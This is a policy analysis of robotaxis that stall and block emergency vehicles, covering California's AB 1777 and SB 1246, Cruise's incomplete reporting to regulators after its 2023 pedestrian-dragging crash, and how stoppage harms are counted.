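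A firefighter can phone the company or talk to its staff through the car's voice link. Busy lines cause the worst delays in reaching them, as in the December 2025 power cut. Once someone answers, the easiest solution is for staff to get the car moving remotely, unless the software rejects their advice or the connection is lost.

A police officer can sometimes move a stopped car quickly by taking the wheel. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse out and take another route, according to Futurism. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, and police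 said it had no serious consequences.

A technician could hardly have arrived that fast, so police and firefighters will probably go on moving robotaxis even where companies have crews nearby. But in Austin, moving one took up an officer's time during the response to a mass shooting. At a San Francisco hearing the next day, supervisor Alan Wong said that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance", referring to the American motoring club. Waymo answered that it had added the manual override at first responders' request and did not intend it as the usual solution, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*.

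Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidizing the robotaxi companies. Responders also handle problems other than stalls. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

An officer can't drive Zoox's robotaxi out of the way because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Emergency crews depend on remote staff to make it drive or put it in neutral. Once it is in neutral, crews can push it along a flat street, but they can hardly push it up a San Francisco hill.

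A technician has to reach the stopped car through the traffic it is holding up, which may include other robotaxis. In early December 2025, two empty Waymo cars bumped into each other while turning around on a congested dead-end street in San Francisco, then stopped and blocked a third Waymo. The company's roadside crew had to recover the vehicles and drive them back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

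Longer lines of stopped cars also form. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in a line can't determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). As in the blackout, a crew then has to free the cars in the right order.

Some problems are simple enough for anyone to fix. When passengers forget to close doors, companies pay nearby gig workers to shut them, according to Transport Topics. A car that has lost power is much harder to move. It may not roll, so a tow truck has to reach it and find room to load it.

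### The grass fire near Redwood City

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a car caught fire on Interstate 280 near Redwood City and set the roadside grass alight. The fire spread to the other side of the road, and the California Highway Patrol closed the highway in both directions. Officers escorted some stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the highway, back to an exit. A Waymo robotaxi with a passenger in the back seat was among the stranded cars, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

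The robotaxi at first tried to keep driving south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver who filmed it, said it pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to get around the traffic. It then had to reverse because officers were turning back the cars in front of it. Later, an officer called Waymo, which authorized him to drive the car. He drove it to the exit against the normal direction of traffic and left it in a park-and-ride lot, and Waymo later arranged a private tow.

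The Almanac doesn't report how long each step took, so it is unclear whether the call, the authorization or the drive took longest. The highway patrol said the car was never in autonomous mode while driving the wrong way. That presumably refers to the drive to the exit, since Narciso had already filmed the car backing up.

The software understandably needed help, because the only way out was to drive against the normal direction of traffic, which a robotaxi should almost never do. It was safe that afternoon only because officers had closed the road. A remote assistant could have recognized this, but the software would still have had to accept the route. A person in the driver's seat could follow the officers. Without manual controls, the passenger might have had to get out or wait near a wildfire for a tow truck.

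### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, four days before NHTSA's warning letter about emergency scenes, San Francisco held a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. Mayor Daniel Lurie said more than 100,000 people were in the area, in a statement quoted by Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked parking for hours.

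Lurie later wrote to California's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, he wrote, they were stopped in travel lanes, blocking key streets, halting traffic and trapping city shuttle buses.

Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and some cars had run out of battery while idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Tow trucks eventually removed some of them. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports dozens of stalled cars but only several with flat batteries. Flat batteries therefore made some cars hard to remove, but most of the cars stalled for other reasons.

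Neither remote advice nor a police officer in the driver's seat can move a car with a flat battery, because its motors have no power. The car has to wait for a tow truck, and on 4 July the truck had to get through the same crowd.

Idling alone probably doesn't explain the flat batteries. A stationary electric car uses power mainly for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these drew 3 kilowatts, four hours of standing would use 12 kilowatt-hours, or about 13% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery, which is roughly the size in Waymo's Jaguars. The cars that ran flat were probably already low on charge when the jam began. Waymo could guard against this by recalling low-charge cars before a crowd gathers, which is much easier than towing them out afterward.

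Lurie wants companies to prove that their cars can handle large events before deploying them. Waymo replied that it successfully supported other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup games. That is some evidence that crowds alone don't make its cars fail, but it doesn't explain what went wrong on 4 July.

### How quickly California companies must respond

A California law that sets time limits for the early steps of a recovery took effect three days before the fireworks. The legislature passed the law, AB 1777, in 2024. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official text of its provisions and the later amendments.

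Under AB 1777, companies must run a free phone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to the voice link in each robotaxi. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

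Emergency officials can also send companies a "geofencing message", an order to keep their cars out of a defined area. A company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the limit as two minutes to clear the area. The 30-second limit likewise covers only answering the call, so a company could meet every time limit in AB 1777 without moving its car.

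The DMV added these duties to its permit system through regulations approved on 28 April 2026. Police can now send a company a "notice of noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officers could begin issuing the notices on 1 July, and companies have 72 hours to respond, according to law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). KTVU reports a 24-hour limit for serious cases. The notices may discourage bad driving, but they come too late to help clear a blocked road.

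The permit application requirements probably do more to get stopped cars moved. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must continuously monitor each driverless car and its communication link, using a redundant network. It must also describe how it will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including which staff are responsible for what. J3016's definition of that condition doesn't cover what happens after the car has stopped.

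The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The DMV could presumably use similar powers against a company whose cars kept blocking roads. Losing freeway access is likely to hurt a company's business far more than a notice.

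### SB 1246, from the March draft to the law

Even with these rules, companies had no legal duty to send anyone to a crashed or stalled car, as Conklin (2026) pointed out on behalf of the state's association of cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese, creates that duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

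The final law is much weaker on staffing and deadlines than the March draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the text of the law, still describes the old staffing ratio, so the text itself is the better source.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of remote staff | At least one for every three robotaxis | No ratio, but enough to respond immediately to all calls and incidents |
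| Location of staff | Remote staff and technicians in the United States, with California licenses | Remote drivers in the United States, with licenses valid in California |
| Technicians | At the scene within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Removing the car | Within 5 minutes if it can drive, or 30 if it needs a crew or tow truck | No general deadline |
| Manual controls | An emergency steering wheel in every car | Remote alternatives for cars without controls |
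| Penalties for obstruction | $1,000 after 5 minutes, $5,000 after 30, and $10,000 for interfering with an emergency | Up to $10,000 for obstructing an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician |

Lawmakers loosened the numerical requirements in stages. Amendments in May changed the ratio to one to five and gave technicians 20 minutes to arrive in at least 90% of cases, according to a legislative analysis. The final law includes neither that ratio nor that deadline.

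The law mainly requires a company to dispatch a technician immediately when it learns that a car is immobilized or obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must have the authority and the means to drive or tow the car away. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of these dispatch duties. But a technician who leaves immediately may still take an hour to arrive. The DMV has until July 2028 to adopt guidelines for reasonable arrival times, and the law sets no separate penalty for missing them.

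The 30-minute limit behind the $10,000 penalty starts when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. During the December blackout, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. Under the new law, that delay would have exceeded the limit only if an official had requested a technician within the first ten minutes. Officials therefore have a reason to request one immediately, even if they expect remote staff to solve the problem.

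The fines are also small for a company like Waymo. If it had failed to dispatch technicians promptly to all 63 cars that needed manual retrieval in the blackout, fines of up to $5,000 each would have totaled at most $315,000. That is 63 cents per ride over one week's 500,000 paid rides. Repeated stalls would cost more, and a public lawsuit might hurt Waymo more than the fine.

When a failure affects many cars at once, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. An earlier version of the law applied this requirement to any event affecting "multiple" cars. The Assembly's Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that this could overwhelm dispatchers with minor notices, and the final law covers events affecting a "substantial number" of cars in one jurisdiction.

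The failure must also arise from something the cars share, such as their software or communications. The December backlog would probably qualify, since an overloaded remote assistance system affected the whole fleet. It is less clear that the events of 4 July would qualify, if Waymo is right that traffic caused them. The duty to send technicians would apply either way.

For cars without manual controls, the law requires that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral, make it move as an official directs, "or" turn it off and keep it stationary. Because of the "or", a car that remote staff could only switch off might comply if the provision is read literally, although switching it off would leave it blocking the road. The next paragraph of the law partly addresses this by requiring the company to send a technician or tow truck at once if the car cannot be relocated by these means.

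The law's opening findings state that people giving cars "remote input" must be in the United States, but the binding section covers only remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines give advice, so the new requirement does not appear to apply to them.

### Distance, local lawsuits and federal law

Companies and industry groups objected most concretely to the ten-minute rule. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they argued that a technician might need more than an hour to reach a car on a remote highway. They cited a stretch of Interstate 40 where, they said, exits 50 and 78 are more than 60 miles apart. That figure looks wrong, because California numbers its exits by mileage, which would put these two about 28 miles apart. The objection still holds, because covering 28 miles in ten minutes would require an average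 speed of 168 mph.

Their urban example is weaker. They pointed out that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes, but technicians don't have to start from home. A company can station them around its service area, as fire departments do with engines. Ten minutes might still be too short in heavy traffic, but a separate standard for dense cities would have been more practical than they implied. The final law takes a step toward one by directing the DMV to consider geography, traffic and the size of the local fleet.

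Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued more broadly that the bill prescribed methods when it should have set performance standards. This was a fair criticism of the staffing ratio, since a company with few requests could respond quickly with fewer people. It applies less well to the removal deadlines, which were performance standards, but the legislature dropped them along with the ratio.

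The bill's sponsor, SEIU California, mainly cited the December blackout to argue that existing rules were inadequate for the number of robotaxis already on the road. Cortese wrote that emergency crews "cannot afford to wait on understaffed remote operators". The union may also have an interest in the jobs the bill creates. The bill restricts outside technician services to firms that employ at least 50 technicians or use tow operators with certain public-sector arrangements. The Assembly committee had called an earlier 50-technician rule "seemingly arbitrary", since a small local tow company might arrive sooner. The final law partly addresses that objection through the tow-operator option.

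Opponents also feared a patchwork of local enforcement. The law lets city attorneys and county counsels sue for penalties, which gives San Francisco a power over technician dispatch that it previously lacked. But every jurisdiction enforces the same statewide duties, and a court sets the penalty after considering factors such as the severity of the obstruction and circumstances beyond the company's control. The Assembly committee noted that city attorneys could already take passenger carriers to court for some violations. Some cities seem likely to sue more readily than others, but that is very different from each city writing its own rules for how a robotaxi should drive.

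Texas adopted its own rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders, and these will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California already had state permits when Cruise's cars were stalling in 2022, and its newer laws deal more with what happens after a car stops. An emergency plan can tell an Austin officer how to disengage a Waymo car, but the officer also needs someone at the company to answer promptly, which is why California's 30-second limit is useful.

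Federal law could override, or preempt, some of these state rules if Congress explicitly says so, if federal law is meant to cover the whole field, or if the two sets of rules conflict. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would allow certain cars without manual controls, while the March draft of SB 1246 required an emergency steering wheel. The federal bill would also explicitly preempt state and local laws on automated vehicles. The committee considered the federal bill's passage speculative and concluded in April that preemption was not yet an issue.

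Dropping the steering wheel from the rules removed the clearest conflict with federal authority. States have a stronger claim to regulate how companies staff their phones and dispatch technicians than how manufacturers build cars, which is mainly NHTSA's responsibility. Covington thinks even the DMV's requirement for a two-way voice device might encroach on NHTSA's authority. Losing that requirement would matter because the device may be the fastest way for an officer next to a stalled car to reach the company.

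## Reporting what the car did after a crash

Once a robotaxi is off the street, regulators depend largely on its owner to tell them what the software did. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman and dragged her while pulling over on 2 October 2023, Cruise quickly told regulators about the collision but not about the pull-over. It said that a hit-and-run driver had thrown the woman into the path of the robotaxi, which braked and stopped. Nothing in this account suggested that the software needed fixing, but a month later Cruise recalled it because of a defect in how the car responded after a collision.

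### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car during the pull-over, so they were the first people at the company who could report it. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent them a 14-second video that, according to Koopman, showed the collision but not the pull-over. This was the longest video Cruise's managers had for most of the night.

Koopman found no explanation for why the incident team first rated the crash as minor, at 9:49 p.m., and no sign that remote staff had a set procedure for passing on what they had seen.

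Cruise told the contractor who photographed the trail of blood to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m., but its records don't show who looked at them.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message in a chat channel with 77 employees. He had opened the data from the remote assistance center and worked out that the car had kept driving for one or two car lengths after the collision. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so". Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC, identifies no other employee who had opened this data by then. Koopman points out that the remote staff were contractors, so the report's statement about employees doesn't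 cover them.

The full 45-second video, which shows the pull-over, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody at Cruise knew it was ready until 6:28, because the system alerted staff only after it had uploaded all the car's data. By the end of that morning's first two leadership meetings, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging.

### Letting the video "speak for itself"

Cruise briefed several agencies on 3 October. It planned to play the full video and answer any questions. The company's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, knew the pull-over would need explaining. Notes from a preparatory meeting record her view that it was the "biggest issue candidly".

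At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. He paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the pull-over. Cruise later marked the prepared question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in its talking points.

In an email before the meeting, NHTSA had already asked how the car had moved "following impact" and whether the software or remote staff could tell that the woman was trapped. Cruise was nonetheless waiting for NHTSA to ask, though it did send the agency the full video that afternoon.

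The DMV meeting is harder to reconstruct. DMV officials said the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full version, though one agreed with the DMV's account, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Two employees also recalled Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition". Even if he did, the DMV could not have learned from the term that a person was underneath the car.

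Cruise used the same term in writing on 19 October, when it told the CPUC that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane". That was accurate but left out the dragging, which the CPUC could see in the full video Cruise attached.

Officials at one meeting did learn of the car's movement after watching the video. At 3:30 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise played it without interruption to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the video up to six times. Cruise then confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The DMV later wrote that it had learned of the movement from another government agency.

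Officials could see the dragging in the video only if the connection held and they watched closely. Some DMV officials reportedly looked away in shock after the Nissan hit the woman. Cruise could have solved both problems by telling officials, in one sentence, that its car had dragged her.

Shortly after midnight, before it knew about the pull-over, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it pulled over, dragging the pedestrian. Staff were still giving reporters the same statement that afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to change what the company was saying publicly.

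### The federal reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The version in force in 2023 required Cruise to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise quotes the form's request for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he didn't know about the dragging. Koopman reports that Fenrick and the communications director both approved a draft that didn't mention it. Staff did change "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about two hours after its engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement.

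Some Cruise employees thought the form covered only the collision itself. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details", and Quinn Emanuel rejected it.

The ten-day report went wrong because of a misunderstanding. The same paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news about her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported on 11 October that there were no updates. Company procedure didn't require anyone to check the paralegal's decision.

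Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November, at GM's urging. It added a sentence saying that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". The sentence didn't give the distance or specify that she was under the car.

The omission may have been part of a pattern. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports for NHTSA, it amended four others to add details about what its driving system had done. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

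As Cruise understood California's rules, the state also required less explanation of a crash once a robotaxi had moved from testing to regular service. The DMV has a collision form that includes a narrative of the crash, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. The car in this crash was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise sent the DMV only a form with insurance information.

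### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to city officials, which would have made little sense if Cruise had been trying to hide something from the DMV.

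That argument works fairly well for the plan Cruise had before the meetings, but less well for what happened afterward. Interviewees gave secondhand accounts of an employee saying that Cruise had "dodged a bullet" because the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterward doesn't prove an intent to deceive beforehand. That is true, but an employee who knew that the DMV had missed the dragging could have told the agency.

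The review also had limits, most of which Quinn Emanuel acknowledged. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Its account of the disputed DMV meeting therefore rests mainly on Cruise's documents and the interviewees' recollections.

Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's, even though GM had pushed for the corrected report. He also criticizes the redactions in Exponent's analysis and the gaps in the interviews. Most importantly, he argues that Cruise misled reporters, and through them the public, and that at some point it did so intentionally, whatever happened in the briefings. Cruise's decision to leave its press statement unchanged supports his argument.

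The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The agency noted that a company can break its rules by leaving out essential facts, so it didn't need to prove intent. It also called Cruise's public claim to have "proactively shared information" misleading. The CPUC counted 15 days of withheld information, but Cruise had some defense on timing because the agency had given it 14 days to answer written questions, and it met that deadline. The deadline didn't excuse the incomplete account Cruise had given by phone on 3 October.

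In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned Cruise's written report. Prosecutors accepted that technical trouble had interrupted the video at the NHTSA briefing, so their account of that meeting is compatible with Quinn Emanuel's. Their accounts of the report are much harder to reconcile, because Quinn Emanuel had attributed its flaws to poor oversight and a misreading of the rules.

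The company's own admission should carry more weight than a preliminary review it paid for, even though the admission was made to settle a criminal case without a trial verdict and the announcement doesn't name the people who had this intent.

### Penalties and the end of the service

| Date | Who acted | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Immediate suspension of its driverless permits |
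| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty and additional collision reporting |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | GM | End of funding for the robotaxi service |

Cruise first offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, a CPUC administrative law judge asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise later agreed to that amount, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowed, and the payment was approved (Chiem, 2024).

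According to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024), NHTSA had the full video before Cruise's one-day report arrived, and said it discovered the omission by watching the video. NHTSA still penalized Cruise, which seems right because an agency that has to compare many crashes can't search every video for a second movement that the company hasn't mentioned.

Prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of the deferred prosecution agreement. They gave the company credit for its internal investigation and for publishing the findings, so the Quinn Emanuel review probably helped the firm's clients, even though the clients later admitted more than the review had found.

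The three penalties total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Koopman suggests that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The DMV's order partly supports this, but it cites both the omission and doubt that Cruise's cars could respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. That doubt would have remained even if Cruise had disclosed everything on 3 October.

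After the fire-truck collision in August, the DMV asked only for a smaller fleet. It might have accepted something similar in October from a company it trusted, although the injuries were much worse. Poor disclosure also can't fully explain GM's decision, which came more than a year later and which GM attributed to the cost of expanding the service and growing competition.

### What a complete report would contain

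A complete report would list every movement the car made after the first impact, with who saw it and when. Cruise could have included the following in its one-day report on the 2 October crash.

| What the car did | Who saw it or worked it out |
|---|---|
| Stopped briefly after hitting the woman | Wood, from remote assistance data, by 3:45 a.m. |
| Drove on about 20 feet with her underneath | One remote operator saw the car pulling over; a contractor photographed the traces that night; Wood described the movement at 3:45 a.m. |
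| Stopped again with her trapped | Remote staff, who were connected by then, and emergency crews by 9:37 p.m. |
| Stayed still while crews freed her | Remote staff, at the crews' request |

Cruise couldn't yet fully explain why the car had moved, but it could have left the cause blank and promised an update. It should also have stated plainly that a person was under the car, whatever else it wrote about a minimal risk condition.

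Filling in the second column would require better records than Cruise seems to have kept. Koopman recommends that remote staff log what they tell the incident team and alert emergency services whenever someone may be hurt. He found no sign that Cruise called 911 that night. The log would also show when a company learned that its car had moved, the question that started much of the dispute over Cruise's honesty.

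Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report, and that Cruise promptly amend reports when it learns more. Federal rules allowed more time for amendments. If Cruise had first discovered the dragging on 12 October, the day after its ten-day report, it would have had until 15 November to tell NHTSA in writing.

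## Counting the harm that stopping causes

Federal rules required Cruise to report the October 2023 dragging because its car had hit someone, though the reports it filed were incomplete. In June 2023, a Waymo car kept a fire engine in its station for eight minutes without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current federal crash-reporting order, defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. If a patient gets worse while an ambulance waits behind a stalled robotaxi, nobody has to report a crash because there was no impact, and insurers have no vehicle damage to record.

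### What each record counts

Several other records cover parts of this harm.

| Record | What it counts | Who compiles it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Impacts that a robotaxi was part of or contributed to | The companies, for NHTSA |
| State stoppage reports, since 2025 | Stops that end only with outside help | The companies, for the CPUC |
| Retrieval counts | Cars that staff had to go out and fetch | The companies |
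| Fire department reports | Interference that an officer decided to write up | Fire officers |
| City incident counts | Calls to 911 and to 311, the non-emergency line, plus reports from bus drivers and fire officials | SFMTA |

The federal order counts a robotaxi as involved in a crash between other vehicles if the robotaxi's driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash. But its automated driving system must have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact. Taken literally, this could exclude a stalled car whose system had shut down a minute before someone ran into it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry trade group, wants to shorten the window to five seconds, which would exclude more such crashes. The 2025 order also introduced a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes, according to a notice in the Federal Register,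 so a minor collision with a stalled robotaxi may now go unreported.

The CPUC collected no detailed data on stalls before 2025. In May 2023 its staff proposed that companies report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected that such stops are a required safety feature and don't always indicate a problem. They offered to report only retrievals. San Francisco thought even a record of every request for remote assistance could be useful.

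CPUC's *Decision 24-11-002* (2024) adopted a new term, "stoppage event", for when a car stops, can't proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into fleet-wide averages. For stops of two minutes or more during passenger service, the company must report where the car was, what it was blocking, how the stop ended, and when any staff set off and arrived.

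This definition avoids the argument over minimal risk conditions, but it leaves out a car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then drives away without help. The Cruise car that blocked a ladder truck on Post Street in July 2023 might not count today, because it drove away on its own. The CPUC also waived the outside-help test for the first quarter of 2025, which makes that quarter's figures hard to compare with later ones.

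According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), San Francisco cannot see the detailed reports because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for them. California DMV (2026) has since introduced its own monthly and quarterly reports, which include "vehicle immobilizations".

The city's counts miss most stalls. For the blackout of 20 December 2025, SFMTA found 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, while Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. That is about one incident for every 38 stoppages, although a quarter of the city's entries mention several cars. SFMTA says its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. The city's record is therefore likely to be least complete during emergencies, when stalls can do the most harm.

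Some harms don't appear in any of these counts. That evening, 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

### Per mile, per car or per emergency call

Cruise told the CPUC that it had retrieved 177 stuck cars in San Francisco between 1 January and 18 July 2023. According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), the company said this was one retrieval per 11,500 miles, or one per 79,000 miles "when a passenger was on board".

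The second figure is misleading because Cruise evidently included the miles its cars drove empty. Only 26 of the retrievals involved a passenger, and 26 times 79,000 is about two million miles, the company's entire driverless mileage in the city over that period. The rate per mile with a passenger on board must have been higher.

Those 177 retrievals also amount to nearly one a day. Passengers can use a rate per mile to judge how likely a trip is to fail, but a fire chief has more reason to care about the number of stalls in the city each day, which can rise even as the cars improve. Cruise said its rate had fallen to one retrieval per 30,000 miles by June. At that rate, a fleet that drove 2.6 times as far would need as many retrievals as before.

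Counting incidents per mile can change which company looks worse. The fire department's 2022 and 2023 reports include 46 incidents with Cruise cars and 21 with Waymo cars. San Francisco admitted that it couldn't tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints because it drove less or because it drove better, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). If Cruise drove more than about 2.2 times as far as Waymo in that period, Waymo had more incidents per mile. Cruise claimed to have driven about ten times as far as all its competitors in the city combined, but it clearly stood to benefit from that comparison.

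Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the area affected by the blackout, which works out to nearly two long stoppages per car in 11 hours. At most 829 different cars could therefore have stalled there, far fewer than the 1,500 that SFCTA reported.

The rate per emergency call looks much less alarming. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that day, and its dispatch records list three incidents of interference by Waymo cars, or one for every 267 calls. But many of the crews that responded may never have come near a robotaxi. A better denominator would be the number of times a robotaxi met an emergency vehicle. The companies could presumably estimate this, since their cars are designed to detect sirens, but none of the public records includes it.

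### What it takes to attribute a delay

One of those three incidents involved the ambulance that SFMTA says arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers sent it toward Natoma and Seventh streets at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive.

SFMTA doesn't explain how it calculated the 40 minutes. The second call came 41 minutes after dispatch, so the figure may be the total time since dispatch rather than the delay the car caused. Estimating how long the car delayed the patient's care would require several other facts.

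| What must be known | What SFMTA's account includes |
|---|---|
| When the ambulance reached the stalled car | Only that staff called Waymo at 5:28 |
| When it reached the patient | No time |
| How long the trip would have taken in blackout traffic without the car | Nothing |
| Whether another route was open | Nothing |
| Whether another crew was already treating the patient | Nothing |
| Whether the patient's condition made the minutes matter | Nothing |

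Suppose the ambulance arrived at 6:02, 48 minutes after dispatch. If the trip normally takes eight minutes, it was 40 minutes late. But if dark signals and heavy traffic would have stretched the trip to 18 minutes, the car added only 30. If the crew could also have backed out and arrived by another street at 5:42, the car made ten of those 30 minutes unavoidable, and the other 20 came from waiting behind it. It would be harsh to blame the crew for those 20 minutes, since they probably didn't know how long Waymo would take to move the car.

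These are delays only to the ambulance. If firefighters had reached the patient at 5:20, the patient waited longer for a ride to the hospital but not for first aid. The longer wait might matter a great deal for a heart attack but hardly at all for a broken wrist.

Much of the missing information probably exists. Dispatch records would show when other crews arrived, and Waymo's stoppage reports to the CPUC must include the time and place of each long stop and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. Matching the two would identify delays that nobody had time to write up, but the city has only the dispatch records. A court might need to know whether the car caused a delay of 30 minutes or 40, but Waymo can decide that its cars shouldn't block ambulances without knowing the exact figure.

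### The case for tolerating stalls

The companies' best argument is that their cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). It also estimates that they had 83% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

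Waymo compares its crashes per mile, regardless of who was at fault, with a benchmark for human drivers. A fair benchmark is hard to choose. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that a new robotaxi on slow streets in good weather shouldn't be compared with a national average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. He accepts that the industry has made some progress toward fairer comparisons.

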